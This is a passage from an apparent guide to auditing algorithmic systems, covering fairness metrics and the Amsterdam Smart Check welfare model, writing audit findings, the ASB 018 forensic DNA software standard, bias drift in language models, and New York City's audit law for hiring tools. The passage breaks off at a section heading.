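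The model predicted whether an application was worth investigating. "Fraud" describes that target loosely, because an application with an honest mistake could also be worth investigating. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

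### Features and labels

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

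The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, so if staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The training data also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the welfare population.

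### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The results of such a test go into a confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's error rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Per 10,000 people in each group, they work out at roughly these counts:

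| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positives, TP) | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged, but nothing to investigate (false positives, FP) | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating (false negatives, FN) | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Not flagged, and nothing to investigate (true negatives, TN) | 2,261 | 3,928 |

An auditor can calculate at least four measures from these counts. Rounding may change the last digit.

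| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The last three measures have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, and differ only in the denominator. The false positive share is that number divided by the whole group, the false discovery rate divides it by everyone the model flagged, and the false positive rate divides it by everyone who had nothing to investigate.

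Dutch applicants are worse off by the false discovery rate, because the model is more often wrong when it flags one of them. Non-Dutch applicants are worse off by the other measures. Their false positive share is 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, and among people with nothing to investigate, the model is 1.7 times as likely to flag those who are not Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. That share was almost twice as high for applicants with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

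### Why the measures disagree

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are actually worth investigating. In the table, the base rate is 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants, or (3,536 + 2,435) / 10,000, and 47.0% for Dutch applicants. Both are far above the 7% of applicants that caseworkers normally flagged, so the people in the table were probably not typical applicants, and the percentages don't show what an ordinary applicant would have faced.

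An identity published by Chouldechova in 2017, and restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), connects the base rate to the errors:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people worth investigating whom the model flags. The rest are the false negatives, so 1 − TPR is the false negative rate.

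It follows from two ways of writing the number of false positives for each true positive. From the flags alone, the number is (1 − PPV)/PPV. From the whole group, it is FPR × (1 − p) divided by TPR × p. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives the identity. For the first model:

- Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 ≈ 0.44
- Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 ≈ 0.26

The middle term is smaller for non-Dutch applicants because the model's flags were more often correct for them. But their base rate was higher and the model caught a larger share of those worth investigating, and together these two differences outweighed the smaller middle term.

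A model can produce this pattern even if it treats everyone's score the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates a score that means the same thing in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any shared threshold, the model wrongly flags more of the innocent people in the group with the higher base rate and misses fewer cases there. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 equalizes the false positive rates by raising that group's rate to 26.9%. This doesn't help anyone in the first group, and the model wrongly flags more people in the second.

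The base rates in Amsterdam may be wrong because they depend on staff's judgements. If staff were too quick to label non-Dutch applications "worth investigating", some of the model's apparent true positives were really false positives, and the gap in false positive rates was wider than the table shows.

### What cannot be equal

When base rates differ, a model cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups unless it never flags anyone wrongly. A perfect predictor is the usual example of this exception, but a model that misses some cases can also qualify. Real models do make false positives, so at least one of the three measures has to differ, though any two can match.

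Lighthouse Reports is wrong to go further and call it "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing the gap in false positive rates will widen the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. Suppose a new model flags 30 of every 100 people in each group, and 10 of those 30 flags are wrong. The flag rate, false positive share and false discovery rate are now equal across the groups, despite the different base rates. The false positive rates are 10/40.3, or 25%, and 10/53.0, or 19%. The gap between them is 6 percentage points, down from 18 with the first model, and every other gap in the table has also shrunk.

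Such a model would miss more of the cases worth investigating, and it may not have been possible to build one from Amsterdam's data. But the chosen measure did not require the city to accept unequal false discovery rates.

Nearly equal results are also easier to reach than exactly equal ones. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) shows that if practitioners accept a small margin of error, many models come close to equality on all three measures, even with moderately different base rates. Better predictions also help narrow the gaps. With Amsterdam's base rates, a model that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be right in 93% of its non-Dutch flags and 89% of its Dutch ones. An auditor should therefore ask how large the remaining gaps are and what trade-offs narrowing them would involve, and should not accept conflict between the measures as an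 excuse for any gap.

### Reweighting the data

The developers tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not been, and less weight to the other two groups.

Invented numbers show the idea. Suppose the data has 100 people in each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western ones carry the label "worth investigating". The developers could weight the cases like this:

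| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, nothing to investigate | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, nothing to investigate | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to use other features as a proxy for nationality.

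On the test data, this made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The developers had not tried to correct any other bias, and men were as likely as before to face a needless investigation. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. The journalists found this when they checked for bias against parents, which the city had not done.

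Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

Before the results were in, the city stated in its public entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and could judge applications better than staff. An employee would check each flag before a full investigation, and another would make the final decision.

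The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications during the 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, and the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, from April to August. The bias was now reversed, as the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, although the aim had been to reduce it, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

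The city's account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures for these findings, whereas the journalists published their data and code, so their account is easier to check. The comparison with the old process is weak in both accounts. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same period to compare it with.

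In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to work on the model. The city council agreed with him the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the bias may have reversed

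Nobody has established the cause. There are several candidates, and more than one may have contributed:

- **The threshold.** The model had learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but considers the reversed bias harder to explain.
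- **Reweighting.** A correction that balanced the test data may have gone too far on new applications. This could explain the result for nationality, but less easily the result for gender, which the developers had not tried to correct.
- **Different applicants.** The people who applied in mid-2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting work and incomes.
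- **Different judgements.** Staff decided which flags were right, and they may have applied another standard once an investigation had real consequences. The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence.
- **Chance.** Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. That is a 22% difference, but z is only 1.4, so chance could explain it. With 24.4% and 20%, z is 2.1, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

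An auditor could narrow this down by also scoring the pilot applications with the original model, to see what reweighting had changed. The auditor could also have two investigators judge the same applications separately, without seeing the scores, and arrange for investigations of a random sample of the people the model did not flag. The first step can be done entirely by computer. The others take staff time and would subject some people to needless checks, which is the harm the city was trying to prevent.

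### What testing could not settle

The strongest opposition came before the first bias test, from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on matters affecting people on benefits. In March 2022, after several meetings with the developers, the council asked the city to end the project. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

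The developers removed age and some other variables in response. This addressed one of the council's complaints, that using year of birth was discriminatory, but not its demand to stop. The city could reasonably have replied that 3% was the wrong figure, since the model also looked for honest mistakes. Even so, a better error rate would not settle whether a city should score everyone who asks for help to find a small number of problems. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said a discriminatory system was exactly what the council had feared.

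The choice of measure was also a value judgement. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. But a Dutch applicant could fairly object that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for everyone. The false positive share also has a weakness, because its denominator includes people who were worth investigating. Even if the share had been 15% in both groups, a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would have had a 37% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch person.

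Specialists do not agree on a general answer either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check could be compared to either, since a flag led only to a second look, but that look might include a visit to the applicant's home. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. An auditor can show the city how each choice would affect each group, but elected politicians should decide. Amsterdam's city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

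Stopping the model did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because auditors who compare a model with perfection will always favour the existing process. But van der Vliet had said all along that the existing process discriminated too, and its faults are a reason to repair it, with or without a model.

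Organisations still disagree about whether governments should profile welfare recipients at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow cities to do so under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and to stop using them now, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*. Better procedures may not win recipients' trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

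Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The city's stated reason was that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent people on benefits.

### Tests that the city ran for outsiders

The journalists asked for Smart Check's code, documents and data in early 2023. The city quickly sent the code and documentation, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing records of individual applicants. Instead, the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, to the newsroom's knowledge.

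These totals were confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing applicants, including gender, Dutch citizenship, three age limits and parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the first trial and the live pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. The totals were enough to calculate every measure in the table above and to find the disadvantage for parents, without any applicant's file leaving the city.

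The method has serious limits. The journalists had to trust the numbers, since the city could have altered or invented them. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports. However, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. Nobody can use totals to examine anything the tests did not cover. For example, separate matrices for gender and nationality don't show how the model treated migrant women, and answering a new question requires another round of requests.

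Some of these risks are easy to reduce. The organisation can freeze a copy of the data and the model before the first test, so that later runs use the same material. The auditor can watch the run, or include a few made-up cases whose correct results are known. The auditor can also check totals against one another. In any one dataset, the false positives for men and women should add up to the same total as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, apart from people with missing records. This check would catch many honest mistakes, although a careful forger could still get past it.

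## Reaching a judgement and writing the report

By now the consultancy has counts for each step of the retailer's hiring process, notes from interviews with recruiters, a log of objections, and a list of documents it requested but never received. To reach findings, it has to compare this evidence with the agreed criteria, decide how sure it is of its conclusions, and work out who should do what by when.

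### From evidence to a finding

At the video step, 50 of the 150 women who began an application gave up, while all 100 men carried on. A weak finding might read: "The video component may present challenges for some applicants. The company should consider reviewing the user experience." The retailer could comply with that recommendation by holding one meeting.

A stronger version, with a few more invented details, has seven parts:

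| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Applicants who cannot complete the video step can apply another way |
| Evidence | The application offered no other way. At this step, 50 of 150 women and none of 100 men left (z = 6.5). The video froze on two of five common phones |
| Confidence | High that no alternative existed and that more women left. Low on the reason, because only 12 of the 50 women answered the auditor's questions |
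| Consequence | Not met. The retailer should add a written option and invite the 50 women to apply again |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can change the application form |
| Deadline | 1 March |
| Follow-up | In June the auditor repeats the phone test and counts who has left since 1 March. The finding closes if the written option works on all five phones and the rates at which women and men leave differ by less than 5 percentage points |

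The consultancy is more confident in some parts of this finding than in others, so it states its confidence in each part. If it gave the whole finding a single rating, the retailer could use the doubt about why the women left to dispute that the option was missing. The evidence also has to be relevant. The phone test shows that the video can freeze, but not that it froze for these women. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), which deals with audit reports written by language models, argues that readers should be able to see the evidence and check its relevance.

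The written option is a repair that helps future applicants, while the invitation to the 50 women is a remedy for people the fault has already affected. Remedies are easy to forget because the people who need them have usually left the process.

The consultancy sets in advance the threshold for closing the finding, so that it doesn't end up arguing with the retailer about whether a fall from 33% to 15% is good enough. If the retailer misses the deadline, the consultancy should tell the board and publish the finding as overdue, and any certificate that depends on it should lapse. The contract should also commit the retailer to fixing problems within a set time, because most auditors in the 2022 field survey reported that the audited organisation would not commit to this.

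### Limiting use, stopping, or declining an opinion

A limit on use makes sense if the tool fails under conditions that staff can recognise beforehand. If the vendor has evidence that the scores predict performance in call-centre jobs but has never tested them for warehouse jobs, the auditor can recommend that the retailer use them only for the call centre. Telling recruiters to ignore the score for applicants whom the model misjudges would be pointless, because recruiters cannot tell who those applicants are. Someone also has to enforce the limit, for example by switching off scoring for other jobs.

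The auditor should recommend stopping the system if the harm is serious or hard to reverse and no limit would contain it, or if nobody can show that the score serves its purpose. A suspension with conditions for restarting may be enough. Amsterdam's alderman ended Smart Check because the city could not rule out that it discriminated. That decision in effect put the burden of proof on the model's supporters.

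Sometimes the evidence cannot support an opinion either way. Suppose the tool has scored only ten women and ten men. "We found no significant disparity" might be true, but most readers would take it as evidence that the tool is fair. It is better for the auditor to write that they cannot tell whether the retailer meets the criterion, and why. The report should distinguish evidence that a company withheld from evidence that never existed. A company should not gain by withholding evidence, so a system should not pass overall if the auditor has no opinion on an essential criterion.

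*Frontier AI Auditing* also asks auditors to state their level of assurance, an idea from financial auditing. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has enough evidence to say that the company meets a criterion. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

### A standard that weak audits could meet

An audit's findings can be no better than the criteria used to reach them. Jin and colleagues' study of forensic software shows what can happen when those criteria are vague. The study concerns ASB 018, a standard for testing software that interprets DNA from crime scenes. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (ASB) published it in 2020.

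A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. A laboratory analyst estimates how many, then gives the software this number, the data from the swab and a suspect's DNA profile. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed than if they had not. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1. A false positive is a ratio that points towards someone who did not contribute, and a false negative is one that points away from someone who did. Laboratories had used one such product, STRmix, in more than 690,000 criminal cases by March 2025, according to its developers.

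Before using the software on real cases, each laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors it knows, to find out which kinds of sample it can handle. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. They found five public reports, all on STRmix: two from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They checked the reports against the standard's formal requirements, and then against its goals, which they inferred from the standard and its factsheet. All five audits could count as compliant, but the researchers found shortfalls at all five stages of an audit:

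| Stage | Goal | What audits did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst | Two gave the software the true number of contributors in place of an analyst's estimate | Separate requirements for performance and for user inputs |
| Criteria | Set acceptable performance in advance | Called results "high", "close" or "as expected" | Laboratories must "address" accuracy, but need not define what is acceptable |
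| Testing | Use enough samples of varied types | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person | "Sufficient" has no definition |
| Judgement | Restrict use where the software fails | None ruled out any type of sample because of a failure | "Limitations" has no definition, and laboratories need not state any |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Described samples as "varying" and left out results | Documentation for outsiders is "incumbent upon" laboratories, where other requirements say "shall" |

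Under the standard, a laboratory's tests "shall also consider" what happens when the analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. The laboratory can comply by changing the number for one sample and noting whether the ratio rises or falls. It does not have to measure how often wrong estimates lead to wrong results, which is what a defendant would want to know. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in those samples.

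The word "sufficient" also leaves a lot of room. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for false positives and false negatives, and New York tested 40 in 2021. On the most permissive reading, which Jin and colleagues used, two samples of any kind would do. The difference matters even if every test goes well. If the software fails on a share f of mixtures, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result would leave plausible:

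- 2 mixtures: 78%
- 17 mixtures: 16%
- 40 mixtures: 7%

Without a threshold, no result had to count as a failure. In Maryland's tests the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, yet the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's 2021 report called some wrong results "not unexpected". Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive, but this does not prevent a false positive with a very large ratio.

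A laboratory that wants to restrict the software's use has to base the restriction on something the analyst can see, such as the estimated number of contributors. If it banned five-person samples but its analysts mistook most of them for four-person ones, the software would still interpret those samples.

### Warnings about the draft

When ASB invited comments on a draft, one commenter warned that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that "are wholly inadequate". In line with its rules, the board replied that it could not act on the comment because it contained no specifics. But the board also turned down specific requests. One commenter wanted laboratories to test mixtures that include relatives, whose DNA is harder to tell apart, and the board answered that further requirements would be too prescriptive. Three of the five audits did not explicitly test such mixtures.

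Another commenter asked for a minimum number of samples, or a rule for deciding how many are enough. The board replied that no single number would suit every laboratory, which is a fair objection to a fixed minimum but does not address the request for a rule. A standard could require each laboratory to state the failure rate it wants to rule out and calculate the number of samples from the formula above. To rule out a rate of 5%, a laboratory would need 59 tests without a failure.

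In the next round of comments, ASB did agree to change "should" to "shall" in the requirement about wrong estimates of the number of contributors. The verb that followed was still "consider", so the requirement was now mandatory but didn't define what laboratories had to do.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies state their goals for each stage of an audit, then specify who must do what, the minimum work and any preliminary steps. They also want people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers, to help write it, because laboratories have an interest in flexibility. The requirement could read: "Before testing, the laboratory sets the highest false positive rate it will accept. Its own analysts, who do not know the answers, estimate the number of contributors in every test mixture. The laboratory reports the false positive rate for each estimated number of contributors,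 and does not use the software where the rate exceeds the limit." Each laboratory would still choose its own limit, but outsiders could see the choice and object to it.

The study covers only the standard's first edition and five reports, out of perhaps a hundred for STRmix in the United States. Some similarities between the reports probably come from a template that STRmix's developers supplied. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as experts in cases that involve such software. None of this undermines the main conclusion, because a few examples are enough to show that a weak audit can pass. The study does not show that STRmix is inaccurate or how many laboratories test it badly.

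### What a claim of compliance means in court

Before a US jury hears expert evidence, the judge may hold a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough. Federal courts apply the Daubert standard, and one of its factors is whether standards control how experts use the method. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal district court in Pennsylvania considered TrueAllele, STRmix's main competitor. The court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and wrote that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". In March 2026, the Third Circuit held on appeal that the government had shown the method to be reliable enough to admit, a ruling discussed in Reed Smith's *Third Circuit Upholds Rule 702 Admissibility of Probabilistic Genotype Evidence*.

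A judge who hears that a laboratory complies with ASB 018 learns that it did some testing of each required kind, but not how often the software is wrong about samples like the one in the case. A vague standard can therefore lead to audit washing even when the laboratory truthfully reports that it complies, because the court takes compliance as a sign of quality. The judge should also ask who checked compliance. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, for example, has published its own account of how the product meets the standard, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023).

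A more specific audit can help the defence, because a lawyer can compare a sample with a stated range. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established. Colorado's advice that analysts "exhibit caution" in certain situations is much less useful to a defence lawyer.

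### How long a finding holds

An audit tests one version of a system at one time. When Palm Beach tested version 2.6.2 of STRmix, it relied on its earlier tests of version 2.4 as part of its evidence that results vary little between runs. A commenter had asked ASB for clearer rules on which software changes require new tests, but the board thought its rules were clear enough. A laboratory knows which version it has installed, but a company that uses a language model over the internet may not know that the model has changed.

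Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how well audit results for such models hold up. Each model played a venture capital investor, who read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university, which signalled gender, origin and whether they had an elite education. Facchini submitted each of 216 profiles 25 times per model, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The last round included five extra pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

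Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. It was a dated version, which is supposed to stay fixed, and Facchini used exactly the same prompts. The table gives some of the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

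| Effect on GPT-4.1's investments | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more over the year than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after the strictest correction, which allows for the nine tests and the small number of names (36). An auditor could therefore report that the pattern of bias had changed, but not that the advantage for French names had disappeared. The cause of the change is unknown. The 2025 responses were also saved without the name of the model that produced them, so the evidence for which model it was depends on Facchini's saved code.

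A new model can also show bias in an outcome that the old test doesn't measure. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average than the others, and its 2026 successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the average amounts would have missed this and reported a great improvement.

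The evidence of an advantage for elite universities lasted better, appearing in all 16 sets of results for the original pitch, across five providers. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones, since a shared bias can persist after any one model is replaced. Such an audit could show a buyer what to look for, but not the size of the bias in the model they use. This advantage is also not necessarily unfair, and Facchini does not say that it is.

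Companies that rely on these models may get little warning of a change. Providers' stated minimum notice for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of retiring a model, though their policies promised six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one model to its successor, and announced this in a changelog. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model. Yet New York's law on hiring tools lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year.

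Facchini proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should identify the version that produced it. Companies should use fixed versions where they can, log which model produced each response, and keep the exact prompts. Auditing after model changes is better than auditing only on a set date each year, but it would have missed the unannounced change in GPT-4.1. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of the same model. Companies therefore also need to rerun a small, fixed set of tests regularly, as Facchini's call for continuous auditing implies.

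An audit should run its tests more than once at the start, to learn how much the results vary when the system has not changed. The advantage for elite universities in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and with only one repeat Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed or the results were noisy.

If the hiring tool's vendor uses an outside language model, the consultancy's figures for the scores may go out of date as soon as the provider updates the model. A new cutoff or a different job would also be a reason to repeat the calculation. The finding about the video step would still hold after any of these changes, because it depends on the application form. The report should therefore state which changes would make each finding out of date.

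### What an outsider needs to see

*Audit Cards* (2025) scored 20 reports on evaluations of AI systems and found that they rarely specified when their results would become obsolete. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background, which readers need to judge possible bias. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check.

Besides the results and a formal opinion, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* suggests that a public report include a statement on the auditor's independence and a summary of the work. An outsider who wants to check that work needs more. At a minimum, the report should contain:

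- the system, its version and settings, the dates of the tests, and what the audit did not cover
- who did the audit, their background, who paid them, and which tests the vendor or deployer ran
- each criterion, its threshold, and the date on which the auditor fixed it
- the counts behind each result, how the auditor chose the samples, and why there were enough of them
- a result for each criterion (met, not met or no opinion), with the reasons and the degree of confidence
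- the overall opinion, the level of assurance and any reservations
- any uses that the findings rule out, in terms that staff can recognise
- for each failure, the repair, the remedy, the owner, the deadline and the company's reply
- what the auditor requested and did not receive, what the company redacted, and which objections from affected people remain unresolved
- the changes that would make each finding out of date, the latest date for repeating the tests, and where the auditor will publish the results of the follow-up

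## What happens when the law requires an audit

The retailer commissioned its audit by choice. If it used the hiring tool to fill jobs in New York City, it might have had to. EU law also requires audits of the largest online platforms, and US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades because regulators expect it. The three regimes differ on five questions:

| | New York City hiring tools | EU online platforms | US lending |
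|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, which designates the platforms | The law, which covers companies that lend directly to consumers |
| Who audits | An outside auditor | An outside firm that the platform appoints | The lender's own team, and then government examiners |
| Against what standard | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The platform's legal duties, with few fixed thresholds | A ban on discrimination, with no fixed threshold |
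| Who reads the result | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | The Commission, and the public in a version without confidential material | The examiners, in confidence |
| What follows | Fines for a missing audit, but nothing for a bad result | Recommendations and possible enforcement | Instructions to fix problems, and possible enforcement |

A lender carries out a first-party audit when a team separate from a model's developers checks whether the model complies with the law, though lenders do not call these tests audits.

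### New York City's rules

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

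The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer does this only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. If the retailer rejects everyone below a cutoff, the law applies. If it instructs recruiters in its manual to weigh the score equally with work history and availability, it can conclude that the law does not apply, and no outsider will know whether recruiters follow the manual.

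The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

The rules define a candidate as someone who has submitted an application in the required format, so the 50 women who gave up at the retailer's video step would not count as candidates.

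The final rules for New York City's AI hiring law don't give candidates a right to "opt out" of the tool, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to one. Employers have to explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but they don't have to offer one.

For a tool that scores candidates, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. This can give a very different answer. Of the retailer's 200 applicants, 100 score above the median. Suppose they are 46 women and 54 men, while the retailer's higher cutoff lets through 30 women and 50 men as before:

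- Impact ratio at the median: 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85
- Impact ratio at the cutoff: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Both ratios come from the same scores, but they differ because 16 women and only 4 men scored between the median and the cutoff. An audit that reported only the scoring rate would show a ratio of 0.85, although the tool passed women at 0.60 times the rate of men.

### Why a missing audit proves little

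For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. Five months after the law took effect, the students had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have sent its notices by email. Less innocently, it might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, might have hidden the report deep in its website, or might have read the results and decided not to publish them. A job seeker cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count only the employers that comply.

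Some employers may also have no audit to publish because they stopped using AI hiring tools altogether. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had done so even without enforcement. Nobody knows how many stopped, or whether the recruiters who took over were any fairer.

Employers with bad results have the strongest reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring one. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If 2 of those 40 publish, along with 18 of the other 60, the public sees 20 audits, and 90% of them report a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits. This selection may be one reason nearly all the audits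 the students found reported ratios above 0.8.

### What the auditors said

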